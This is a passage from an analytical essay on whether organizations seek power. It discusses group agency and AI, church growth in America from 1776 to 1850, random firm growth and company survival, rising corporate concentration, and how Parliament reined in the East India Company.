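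The same reasoning can also commit a group to expanding. Suppose the members of a union have accepted, by different majorities, that raising wages comes before everything else and that only a bigger union can raise them. Consistency then commits the union to recruiting, even if most members would prefer to keep it small. An organizer who carries out the policy need not want power, any more than Russell's robot does. The argument mainly helps explain power-seeking by showing how an official could be bound to pursue growth that neither the official nor most members want. But the commitment depends on what the members accepted earlier. If they had also agreed to cap each branch at 100 members, consistency would limit recruitment just as firmly.

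A consistent policy would also not be enough to make the union grow. Members who never wanted a bigger union may recruit half-heartedly, or withdraw the earlier decisions once they see that these lead to expansion. Pettit's reconsideration procedure gives them a chance to reverse those decisions, so a group that once voted for the reasons to expand isn't bound to expand.

### Group agents and machines

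List's 2021 article compares group agents with AI systems. He holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to pursue what it wants in light of what it believes. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Because these conditions don't require human emotions, hopes or fears, he counts organized groups and some AI systems as agents even though they lack human minds. He suggests treating group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence.

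List supports this with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behavior by supposing that it has beliefs and goals. A volcano fails because physics predicts its behavior better. Animals can pass, and List thinks companies do too. He remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

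List's definition of an agent leaves out emotions, so it is not evidence that agents can lack evolved emotions. The definition is still useful because it separates having a goal from having the feelings that usually accompany goals in animals. It also covers an agent with very few goals, such as a machine whose only goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees. Every company that meets the conditions does so with the help of people who have feelings, which makes it an imperfect model for a machine.

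List was mainly interested in responsibility. He thought regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had built them to act as moral agents, or if somebody had agreed in advance to accept liability. Moral agency requires more than the three conditions. A company or a machine could have beliefs and goals, and act on them effectively, without being able to recognize a moral reason to stop.

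## Selection among American churches

A population of organizations can shift towards growth even if nobody in it wants power and no organization has goals of its own. American churches did something like this between the Revolution and 1850. In *The Churching of America, 1776–1990* (1992), the sociologists Roger Finke and Rodney Stark estimated each denomination's share of American churchgoers at both dates, counting members' children as well as members. *Why Upstarts Win in America*, Le Beau's 1995 review of the book, calls the Methodists one of history's biggest winners. The Congregationalists, the heirs of the New England Puritans, went from the largest denomination to one of the smaller ones.

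| Denomination | Share in 1776 | Share in 1850 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodist | 2.5% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| Catholic | 1.8% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| Baptist | 16.9% | 20.5% | 4.3% |
| Presbyterian | 19.0% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Episcopalian | 15.7% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Congregationalist | 20.4% | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The last column is calculated from the shares, assuming about 420,000 churchgoers in 1776 and 7.9 million in 1850, as Finke and Stark's estimates imply. No denomination in the table shrank. The Congregationalists nearly quadrupled, but they grew more slowly than the country's population, which grew by about 3.1% a year. The Methodists grew more than twice as fast as the population.

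### Cheap preachers and camp meetings

In most colonies that had an official church, it had been Congregationalist or Episcopalian, and both denominations were used to state support for a minister in each parish. Their ministers were highly educated. Mark David Hall, in American Creation's *Adherence Rates, Calvinism, and the American Founding* (2010), puts the share of Congregational ministers with a college degree at 95%. Such ministers were scarce and expected a salary, so few went to the frontier, where congregations were poor.

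The Methodists and Baptists had much lower costs. As Finke and Schwadel explain in *Religion and Religious Affiliation*, a Baptist congregation usually chose one of its own members to preach, and he kept farming for a living. Unpaid volunteers led the local Methodist groups, and a low-paid travelling preacher, called a circuit rider, supervised all the groups in his area. Both denominations could therefore start a church wherever a few people would gather, and rarely lacked a preacher.

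Both denominations also held camp meetings, outdoor revivals where preachers called on large crowds to convert. Between 10,000 and 25,000 people attended the one at Cane Ridge, Kentucky, in August 1801, according to the University of Groningen's *The Second Great Awakening*. Francis Asbury, the leading Methodist bishop, described camp meetings as "fishing with a large net" and told his clergy to hold them every summer. The Presbyterians had the same opportunity, since one of their ministers, Barton Stone, helped organize Cane Ridge. But their church charged Stone and other clergy with insubordination for failing to affirm strict Calvinist doctrine, and he left to start his own movement.

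The frontier explains only part of the change. In New England, leaving out Rhode Island, the Congregationalists' share fell from 67% to 28%, while the combined share of Baptists and Methodists rose from 12% to 41%. In long-settled Connecticut, the combined share rose from 9% to 39%.

### How selection among organizations works

Selection among organizations requires three conditions. The organizations must differ in their practices, those practices must persist as members come and go, and the differences must affect how fast the organizations grow or how long they last. American churches met all three. Some paid educated ministers, while others relied on farmers to preach, and new preachers learned their church's practices from older ones. Relying on farmers was cheaper and produced more congregations.

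Small differences are enough if they last. Suppose that two churches start with equal numbers, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 1%. After 74 years, the time from 1776 to 1850, the ratio of their sizes is

(1.03 / 1.01)⁷⁴ ≈ 4.27.

The faster church then has 4.27 / 5.27 of the members, or about 81%, and the slower church has 19%. The slower church has still doubled in size, so its members may see no reason to worry. The combined growth rate has risen from 2% in the first year to about 2.6%. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that churches had become more eager to recruit, although neither church had changed.

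This calculation leaves out the members' motives. A circuit rider may have believed that he was saving people from hell, and a Congregational minister that God deserved a learned clergy. Both could have been sincere, with no interest in their church's size for its own sake, and the population would still have moved towards churches that recruited. The historian Martin Marty objected that the world Finke and Stark describe has no God or faith in it, a complaint that Adams and Hedden mention in *Why the upstarts are the winners*. That criticism has more force against an account of why people believed than against an account of why one group of believers came to outnumber another.

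Deliberate choice, as well as selection, shaped the churches. Asbury promoted camp meetings because he saw that they worked, and Finke and Stark argue that the great revivals were well-organized marketing rather than spontaneous outbursts. These leaders chose methods they thought would serve their church's purpose. Selection explains why churches with such leaders became typical, but not how the leaders arrived at their methods. The Methodists' recruiting is also a doubtful example of power-seeking, because converting people was their task. But selection would spread any lasting practice that made churches grow, even one unrelated to their purpose.

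Success can also undermine the practices that produced it. After 70 years of rapid growth, the Methodists slowed to the pace of the older churches as they gradually replaced their travelling preachers with settled, seminary-trained ministers. Members who objected left to form stricter groups. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* (Chaves and Gorski, 2001) cites evidence that religious groups tend to get more commitment from their members when they are a small part of the population, which is another possible cause of the slowdown.

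### Survival without maximizing

The economist Armen Alchian had described this kind of process for companies in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers cannot maximize profit when the future is uncertain, because each choice has a range of possible results. One choice may offer both a higher average profit and a greater risk of ruin than another, and a manager cannot choose between them just by aiming to maximize profit. A company survives by making some profit, for whatever reason. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly.

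Alchian illustrated selection with the example of thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted although they were lucky. If somebody moves the gas stations to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. American churches went through a similar change when states withdrew their support from official churches. Farmer-preachers already existed, but their rivals could no longer count on public money.

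Alchian's theory also allows for deliberate choice. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Companies copy whatever successful companies seem to share, including customary markups like the one in Cyert and March's department store. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. Copying makes selection among organizations faster than selection among animals, because an organization can adopt a rival's practice without being replaced by the rival.

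He also warned against reading too much into survival. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped as soon as the two players were level, around a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a few would continue for a thousand years if their heirs took over. The survival of one old church or company is therefore no evidence that its practices were good. The rise of the Methodists is better evidence that their methods worked, because the Baptists gained with similar methods, both gained in many states, and the Methodists' growth slowed after they gave up those methods.

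According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists treat it as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize. The article gives the mainstream reading limited support. Alchian thought economists could often predict which kinds of firm would survive a change such as a rise in wages, but he doubted that the survivors would reach the best possible arrangement, because competition can only select from what somebody has tried.

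### The Shakers and the strength of strict churches

The Shakers, a Protestant sect that came from England in 1774, lived in communities that shared their property. They required all members to be celibate, which worked against growth. Shaker missionaries went to Kentucky after the Cane Ridge revival and converted some of its preachers, but the sect still declined from several thousand members in the first half of the nineteenth century to a handful today, in Maine.

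A celibate sect can last only as long as it keeps attracting outsiders. If 4,000 members each stay for 40 years on average, the sect loses 100 a year and needs 100 converts a year to keep its size. A Methodist congregation could replace many of the members it lost with their children. Celibacy reduces a church's numbers much less when it applies only to some members, as in the Catholic Church, whose priests don't marry but whose other members do. Selection can work against a group like the Shakers without any rival attacking it, and it works the same way against organizations that restrict their own expansion, as the Cistercian monks did when they banned new abbeys.

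The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that demanding churches do well. Much of what a church offers comes from its members. *Why strict churches are strong* (2014), a blog post on his theory, gives the example of the early Christians, who had to nurse the sick and so received nursing when they fell ill themselves. People can enjoy these benefits while contributing little, which economists call free riding, and a church can't easily measure who is sincere. But it can require something visible and inconvenient, such as odd clothes or giving up alcohol, and people who care little about the church then leave. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) likewise describes strict churches as making people choose between taking part and leaving.

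A hypothetical example shows why devout members might gain from a rule that is useless in itself. Suppose that half of a congregation gives six hours a week and half gives two, and that each member's benefit equals the average number of hours, which is four. The church then bans dancing, which is worth 1 to a devout member and 7 to a casual member. The casual members leave because they would lose more than the church could give them. The average rises to six, and the devout members are left with 6 − 1 = 5, up from 4. If dancing had been worth 3 to them, the ban would have left them worse off. Strictness therefore helps only up to a point, and the Shakers were probably well past it for most people.

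A strict rule makes a church smaller at first, so it leads to growth only if the remaining members recruit more people than the casual ones would have. Iannaccone's theory also explains how a rule that members follow purely out of faith can help their church spread. A ban on dancing can drive away free riders even if nobody adopted it for that purpose.

### How good the membership figures are

Hardly anyone counted American churchgoers in 1776, so *American religion in 1776* (Stark and Finke, 1988) estimates their number using a Carnegie Institution project on colonial churches and a series of books on colonial clergy. Multiplying an estimated 3,228 churches by 130 people each gives a total equal to 17% of a population of about 2.5 million.

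The shares also seem to assume that churches were about the same size. Ostling (2016) reports that Finke and Stark's book counts 668 Congregational churches in 1776. That is 20.7% of the 3,228 churches, very close to the 20.4% of people they assign to the denomination. Hall writes that Congregational churches generally had the largest congregations. If they were on average twice as large as the others, their true share was about 34%, and their fall by 1850 was even steeper than the table shows.

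James Hutson, of the Library of Congress, disputed the 17% figure. According to Hall, he argued that Finke and Stark misstated an early estimate of New England's population, used some data from decades later, and relied on formal membership when joining a church was very hard. Hutson calculated that 82% of New Englanders were in Congregational churches alone. Patricia Bonomi and Peter Eisenstadt estimated that 56% to 80% of white Americans were churched in the late eighteenth century. Chaves and Gorski add that churches later made membership easier, and cite the historian E. Brooks Holifield's view that participation has stayed roughly constant since the seventeenth century.

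These objections seriously weaken the claim that Americans became much more religious between 1776 and 1850, but they do less to weaken the claim that churchgoers moved between denominations. The Methodists' own records support the second claim without any estimate for 1776. Their minutes, which Finke and Schwadel cite, list 1,890 Black members in 1785, about 9% of the total, and 42,859 in 1813, about 20%. The whole church therefore grew from roughly 21,000 members to 214,000 in 28 years, or between 8% and 9% a year. Such rates are easier to reach for a new, small church, but they are in line with the 7.8% in the table.

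### Whether competition fills churches

Finke and Stark also claimed that competition among churches raises total religious activity, because each church has to work harder for its members. Researchers tested this by comparing places with many denominations to places dominated by one. Chaves and Gorski found 193 such tests in 26 publications. Diversity went with higher participation in 60 of them and with lower participation in 86, and the other 47 showed no clear link. After Chaves and Gorski excluded tests of single denominations and tests with a known statistical flaw, diversity went with higher participation in only 11 of the remaining 93.

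Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002) went further in *Religious pluralism and participation*, arguing that researchers should abandon almost all of these results, including the negative ones. The usual measure of diversity is 1 minus the sum of each church's squared share of churchgoers. Participation is the percentage of the population that belongs to a church. Both numbers depend on the sizes of the same churches, so they can be correlated even if no church responds to another.

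Suppose every town has one church with 10% of the population and a second church whose size varies for unrelated reasons. Where the second church also has 10%, participation is 20% and diversity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Where it has 40%, participation is 50% and diversity is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32, so diversity seems to reduce participation. Now suppose instead every town has one church with 40%, and the other varies between 10% and 40%. Participation is 50% where diversity is 0.32 and 80% where diversity is 0.5, so diversity seems to increase participation.

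Following the same places over time avoids much of this problem, but such studies have also disagreed. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* found a positive link between pluralism and adherence from 1980 to 1990, with a warning that the denominations had changed between those dates. *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets?* (2020) used four counts from 1980 to 2010 and found that participation later fell in the more diverse counties. The longer series is the better evidence, but it covers a period when the country's older Protestant churches were already in decline.

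Selection among churches doesn't depend on how competition affects total church membership. Fast-growing churches would gain share whether their new members came from other churches or had never been to church before. Finke and Stark could be wrong about the total and still be right that the Methodists' methods won them a third of it.

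## How firms grow, shrink and die

The Methodists outgrew the Congregationalists because their methods brought in more people. But some organizations would end up far larger than others even if they all used the same methods and tried equally hard, because luck accumulates. In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a simple model of how this happens to companies:

next year's size = this year's size × a random factor.

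Under Gibrat's law, a company's yearly percentage growth has the same range of likely values whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. *Scaling behavior in economics* explains that Gibrat also assumed a company's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in earlier years, and that companies don't affect each other.

### Giants without ambition

Suppose that 10,000 firms start with 100 employees each. Every year each firm grows or shrinks by a random percentage, typically about 10%, and falls are as common as rises. More exactly, the logarithm of the random factor follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying sizes means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent shocks grows with the square root of their number. After 50 years, the standard deviation of log size is

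0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71.

The median firm still has about 100 employees. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so each of the 100 largest firms has more than

100 × e^(2.33 × 0.71) ≈ 520 employees.

The ten largest firms have more than about 890 each. A typical one grew in about 33 years and shrank in 17. It differs from the other 9,990 firms only in its luck, though its history might look like determined expansion.

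Growth that is random in this sense can still have causes, such as a clever product or a ruthless sales campaign. The model requires only that good years happen at the same rate to firms of every size, and that one good year doesn't make the next more likely. Gibrat's law is therefore compatible with every firm trying hard to grow. But it weakens the inference from a company's size to its ambition, because firms that try equally hard can end up different sizes.

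### Whether small firms grow faster

Tests of Gibrat's law depend heavily on how economists treat firms that close. *Gibrat's Law*, by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, surveys about 60 studies, including one by Edwin Mansfield from 1962. Mansfield studied almost all the American firms in steel, oil refining and tires over several periods of about ten years between 1916 and 1957, ten cases in all. When he counted a closure as a loss of 100%, the law failed in seven cases. When he counted only survivors, it failed in four. Among firms big enough to produce efficiently, average growth was consistent with the law in all ten cases, but in six of them the growth of the largest firms varied less than that of the smallest.

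Leaving out closures makes small firms seem to grow faster than they do. Suppose 100 firms have ten employees each, ten firms close, and the other 90 grow by 11%. Someone who looks only at the survivors sees 11% growth, but total employment is still about 1,000.

Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, corrected for this and still found that smaller firms grew faster. Santarelli and colleagues report that he used data on 42,339 firms in 100 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1980, and that growth fell with size in 89% of the industries. Large firms departed less from Gibrat's law. Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, studied publicly traded American manufacturers. She weakly rejected the law for the smaller ones and accepted it for the larger ones. A natural reading is that a small firm has a lot to gain by reaching an efficient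 size, and that beyond this point growth depends little on size.

Large firms grew faster than small ones in some periods. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) reports that they had grown significantly faster over the previous decade, though earlier studies had supported Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Santarelli and colleagues describe a study of 1,955 listed British companies between 1948 and 1960, in which larger companies grew faster in 19 of 21 industries, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. If size reliably gave companies both the means and the desire to take more, the largest should have grown faster in most periods.

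Larger companies grow more steadily. According to *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024), the standard deviation of growth rates falls roughly as size to the power −0.2. A company a thousand times larger than another therefore has about a quarter of its volatility (1,000^−0.2 ≈ 0.25). If the larger company were a collection of a thousand independent small businesses, its volatility would be only about a thirtieth of the smaller one's, so its parts must tend to rise and fall together. Managers with very different plans could all value this steadiness and so have an instrumental reason to want a bigger company.

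### Growth that doesn't last

Hall found little correlation between firms' growth rates in different years, whereas a company with a lasting appetite for growth should grow faster than its rivals year after year. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, found that Swedish firms that grew very fast between 1997 and 2008 had a very low chance of doing so again. Their growth rates had been declining in the three years before the spurt.

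That pattern fits Cyert and March's theory, in which managers search for new approaches mainly when they miss their targets. It may also arise simply because small firms often recover from a bad spell on their own.

Other studies found some persistence in growth. Among 7,000 manufacturing firms in the German state of Lower Saxony, growth in one period generally went with growth in the next. In Italy, small manufacturers tended to alternate between expansion and contraction, while manufacturers with more than ten employees tended to keep going in the same direction. Even where growth doesn't persist, companies may still want to grow. A company could try to expand every year and succeed once in a decade, because rivals react or good opportunities are rare. The evidence counts against the idea that a few unusually driven companies grow steadily until they dominate, but it doesn't show how many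 companies would like to.

### How many giants there are

If Gibrat's law operates long enough on a fixed group of firms, it produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of firm sizes follow a bell curve. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, argued that Zipf's law fits American firms better. Under Zipf's law, the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so a tenth as many firms have over 1,000 employees as have over 100.

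Earlier researchers had mostly used data on listed companies, which leave out nearly all small firms. Axtell used a Census Bureau table covering about 5.5 million firms in 1997. Adding up its upper rows gives a quick check of the law, because each size in the first column below is about nine times the one before:

| Employees | Firms at least this large | One ninth of the row above |
|---|---|---|
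| 122 | 75,824 | |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 8,425 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 823 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 94 |

Zipf's law fits well up to about 10,000 employees, but it predicts almost twice as many of the very largest companies as there were. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, applied more rigorous statistics to the Census Bureau's confidential records of individual firms. They found that a lognormal curve fits better than a power law like Axtell's, even among very large firms, and that a mixture of the two fits best. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size*, found that Zipf's law describes Brazil well in every year from 1996 to 2020, though a lognormal curve sometimes does better.

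Chance can produce both curves, so knowing which one is right does little to help detect ambition. Kondo and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of log firm size at 1.7 to 1.8. Firms that started out equal would reach that spread after 50 years if yearly shocks were 25% instead of 10% (0.25 × √50 ≈ 1.77). *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008) shows how adding births and deaths to Gibrat's model can produce Zipf's law. The main condition is that surviving firms grow, on average, just fast enough to make up for the size lost when other firms die. Very large firms then result more from random growth than from any systematic advantage.

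Axtell was not satisfied with explanations of this kind because they contain no economic variables such as costs or wages. He later added in *Firm Sizes* (2006) that the standard random-growth model produces fluctuations quite unlike those of real firms. Real firms undergo extreme changes much more often. According to *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, the sales of about one firm in a thousand rise or fall by a factor of more than 150, which would almost never happen if growth followed a bell curve.

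On average, though, recent American data roughly fit Gibrat's law. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) reports that in every size class, expanding firms add jobs at about 10% a year and contracting firms cut them at about the same rate. Large firms show no general tendency to grow faster than small ones, at least in employment.

### Why selection might favor reliability

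Gibrat's model leaves out rivals and treats a company as a number. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman took a different approach in 1977, proposing to study populations of organizations much as ecologists study populations of animals. Their field, organizational ecology, starts from the observation that organizations are hard to change. Their money is tied up in equipment, some of their people prefer the way things are, and laws and outsiders' expectations also hold them in place. A population of organizations therefore changes mainly because some kinds of organization die out and others replace them.

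In 1984 Hannan and Freeman explained why organizations are so rigid. As *Organizational Ecology* summarizes the argument, producing goods through an organization costs more than simply producing them, because people have to spend time and money maintaining the organization. The extra cost is worth it because organizations are reliable and accountable. Customers can be fairly sure of the quality and timing of what they get, and the organization can document how it reached its decisions, which matters to courts, lenders and donors.

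To perform reliably and account for their actions, organizations need people to do things the same way each time. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the argument that written goals and standard routines make an organization's structure stable, and that it becomes more stable as the organization gets older and larger. In this argument, stability makes members less likely to attempt a change to the organization's core, such as its basic purpose or the customers it serves. If they do attempt one, they have to replace the old structure with an untried one, which makes the organization more likely to fail.

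Selection favors rigid organizations if they die less often than flexible ones. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of rigid and flexible firms, 6% of the rigid firms and 10% of the flexible ones die each year, and no new firms enter. After 20 years, 29% of the rigid firms and 12% of the flexible ones remain, so about 70% of the survivors are rigid. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved a general version of this result, in which the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

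Rigid organizations can still grow. The Methodists multiplied by starting more groups of the same kind, and a restaurant chain can open a hundred identical branches without changing how any of them works. But moving into an unfamiliar business requires changing an organization's core, so this kind of selection would work against companies that try to extend their power in every direction. This selection also has a limit, because customers and technology change, and an organization that perfectly reproduces its old routines may be making something nobody wants.

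Ecologists also found that the number of organizations of a given kind affects how many new ones start and how many fail. *The Population Ecology of Technology* describes how numbers usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, and finally level off or fall. While a kind of organization is new, bankers and customers distrust it, and each additional example makes it seem more normal. Once everyone takes it for granted, newcomers mostly compete for the same customers and money. A company in a young industry may therefore gain more from having rivals than from eliminating them.

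### How long companies last

Young organizations die more often than old ones, which the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called the liability of newness. In Evans's data, about 33% of the young firms and 15% of the old ones dissolved between 1976 and 1980, or roughly 9.5% and 4% a year. New firms have to learn their work and win customers' trust, and they are usually small, so one bad year can put them out of business.

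West German businesses were less likely to fail right after their founding, probably because they could live on their starting capital, and became more likely to fail once they had spent it. Companies might also become more likely to die in old age, either because their rules accumulate or because they have adapted too closely to conditions that no longer exist.

A listed company's age seems to make little difference to its chance of dying. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. The chance of dying in a given year was about the same at most ages, though somewhat lower in the first few years after listing. This is the pattern of radioactive decay, in which half of the remaining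 group disappears in each fixed period, called the half-life.

Daepp and colleagues' estimates of the half-life of companies range from 7 to 12 years. The lowest estimate uses only companies that were born and died during the study, which leaves out the longest-lived ones. Three methods that include the survivors gave 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years. With a half-life of ten years, about 3% of companies would last 50 years.

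Extrapolating further is risky. Assuming a death rate of 10% a year, Daepp and colleagues calculated that of 100 million companies like these, about 4,500 would survive for 100 years and none for 200. But one of their estimates that included surviving companies was 5.8% a year, which would leave about 300,000 companies after 100 years and 900 after 200. Several Japanese and European companies have lasted for centuries. The oldest was reputedly Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that began in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

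"Death" is also a misleading word for much of what happens to these companies. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. After a merger or acquisition, the factories and most of the staff usually carry on under another company's name. If survival were an organization's overriding aim, its directors would fight every takeover, but many listed companies disappear by being bought. Shareholders, for whom the company is a means to an end, often gain from a sale.

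Each of these deaths also expands another company, so a high death rate from mergers is compatible with widespread power-seeking by buyers. Size may offer some protection against takeover. Among more than 2,000 British companies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the smallest were the most likely to disappear, but they and the largest were the least vulnerable to takeover.

### A century of rising concentration

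Individual companies come and go, but large companies as a group have become more important. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) is based on tax statistics for American corporations from 1918 to 2018. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing and mining, most of the increase came before the 1970s. In services, retail and wholesale trade, most of it came afterwards.

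These findings don't contradict a half-life of ten years. Kwon and colleagues measured how much the largest 1% of companies in each year owned, and that total can stay the same even if every company in the group is replaced. Mergers can both shorten the average life of companies and increase concentration.

Chance alone might seem able to produce such a trend, since under Gibrat's law the spread of sizes in a fixed group of firms keeps widening. If sizes are lognormal, the share of the top 1% depends only on the standard deviation of log size. It is 70% when the standard deviation is about 2.85 and 97% when it is about 4.21. Those two values also imply shares of 41% and 87% for the top 0.1%, quite close to the real ones. To widen the spread that much in 87 years, the yearly shocks would need a standard deviation of

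√((4.21² − 2.85²) / 87) ≈ 0.33.

Yearly changes of 33% are plausible for a corner shop, but not for the largest corporations, whose growth is much steadier. The calculation also leaves out the small new firms that constantly arrive and limit the spread. Luck could therefore have contributed to the rise in concentration, but probably doesn't explain most of it.

Economists have proposed several other causes of rising concentration, including economies of scale, weak antitrust enforcement and low interest rates. Concentration has risen more in industries that depend heavily on technology and have high fixed costs, and these industries have also increased their output more. This suggests large companies could often produce more cheaply. A company that grows because customers prefer its prices gains money and influence, but it may be growing no more than its task requires.

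Profits don't settle the matter either. If big companies had used their growing share mainly to overcharge, one might expect profits to take up a rising share of each dollar of sales. Kwon and colleagues found no such trend over the century, although profitability rose slightly after the 1980s. They make no claim about market power, because rising concentration can accompany either stronger or weaker competition. For example, when a company expands into more towns, the national economy can become more concentrated while customers in each town have more companies to choose from.

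### What would count as better evidence

A company's size or age is weak evidence that anyone there sought power, since luck, low costs and reliability can all make a company large or old. Its managers' choices when growth conflicted with their other goals are much better evidence. In some bank mergers, for example, managers kept expanding at their shareholders' expense, and the chief executive's pay rose while the share price fell. Buying a rival to shut it down, or spending heavily to get a law changed in the company's favor, is also evidence of this kind. Even then, one would need to know whether competitors had the same opportunities and turned them down.

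A large company's options depend more on its size than on how it grew. A company that reached the top through 33 good years out of 50 has as much money and as many lawyers as one that planned its rise from the start. Its managers have options that managers of the median firm never had, including some that Carlsmith would expect ordinary people to take once doing so is easy enough. Gibrat's law can explain how such companies arise without ambition, but it doesn't predict how they will use their size.

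## States against powerful companies, from the East India Company to Google

Agents of the English East India Company used its money and soldiers to conquer much of India. Queen Elizabeth I gave the company a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600, and for about 150 years it mainly bought goods such as pepper and cotton cloth through trading posts. By 1765 it was taxing Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. Parliament did not remove it from power until 1858.

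### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

The directors in London planned one early attempt at territorial power. In 1686 they went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and the next year they told their agents in Madras to build up a civil and military power that could support a lasting English dominion. But Mughal forces besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the company had to ask for pardon and pay a fine.

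The company's men in India began the later conquests. According to the National Army Museum, its armies were at first only a few guards at its trading posts, and they started to grow in the 1740s as British-French rivalry spread to India. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta, the company's main post there. Robert Clive led a force from Madras and recaptured it. He and the Calcutta officials then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's generals. In June 1757 Clive defeated Siraj at Plassey and made Mir Jafar ruler.

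The directors had not ordered this and could not have stopped it, because a letter took about six months to reach India. Clive received £234,000 from the new ruler. A parliamentary committee later calculated that Bengal's rulers had given company officials more than £2 million between 1757 and 1765.

In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 East India Company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000. The next year Robert Clive obtained the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. According to the National Army Museum, the company used the taxes to buy Indian goods for export to Britain. Clive told the directors to expect a net gain of about £1.65 million a year. They welcomed the money, but soon told their agents not to seek territory beyond Bengal and the provinces that came with it.

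Their agents went much further. The diwani gave the company the economic, judicial and military responsibilities of a territorial empire, according to *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020). The company needed an army to protect the taxes that paid for it, and every new territory bordered another possible enemy. By the end of the century the company was spending half its income on the military, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*. A commonly cited estimate gives it 260,000 soldiers in 1803, about twice as many as the British army, which the government had cut back during a short peace with France. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, fought such expensive wars that the directors pressed for his recall.

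Private ambition explains Plassey fairly well, since the men who arranged it became rich. After 1765, even an official with no interest in money could have argued for more soldiers and land, because the company had to defend Bengal to keep it. The directors wanted the revenue but not the conquests that came with it.

The people of Bengal suffered from this before Parliament acted. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of 1769–70 run from about one million to ten million. Company officials collected taxes throughout. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that they had collected more in 1771 than in 1768 and attributed the increase to their use of violence.

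### The acts that bound the company

Parliament first took a share of the East India Company's money, £400,000 a year from 1767. In 1772 the company ran out of cash and asked the government for a loan. It got about £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773 alongside the loan. The act put the company's Indian territories under a governor-general and a council of four, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, and forbade officials to take presents. Parliament also limited the company's dividend until it had repaid the loan. The new council could outvote Hastings, the first governor-general, and spent years quarrelling with him.

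In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed to hand the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, and King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it. William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, which could rewrite the directors' instructions on war, revenue and government. The directors kept their trade and their power to appoint officials. The act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes and honour, but Wellesley's wars began there 14 years later.

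The company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years, and each time Parliament could attach new conditions. In 1813, under pressure from merchants in other British cities, it opened the India trade to competitors and left the company only its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended those too and told the company to stop trading. The company continued to govern India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes.

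In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and Britain brutally suppressed the revolt, using many of the Crown's own troops. The Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the company since he was 17, drafted its petition against the change. He argued that the government had shared control of India for decades and so shared the blame for whatever had gone wrong. Some of the company's European soldiers protested at being transferred without a say, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The company survived as little more than a list of shareholders until an 1873 act dissolved it in 1874.

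### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within a few months in 1872 they bought 22 of their 26 competitors in Cleveland. The company shipped so much oil that railroads gave it secret discounts, and its rivals could not match its prices. By about 1880 it refined around 90% of American oil.

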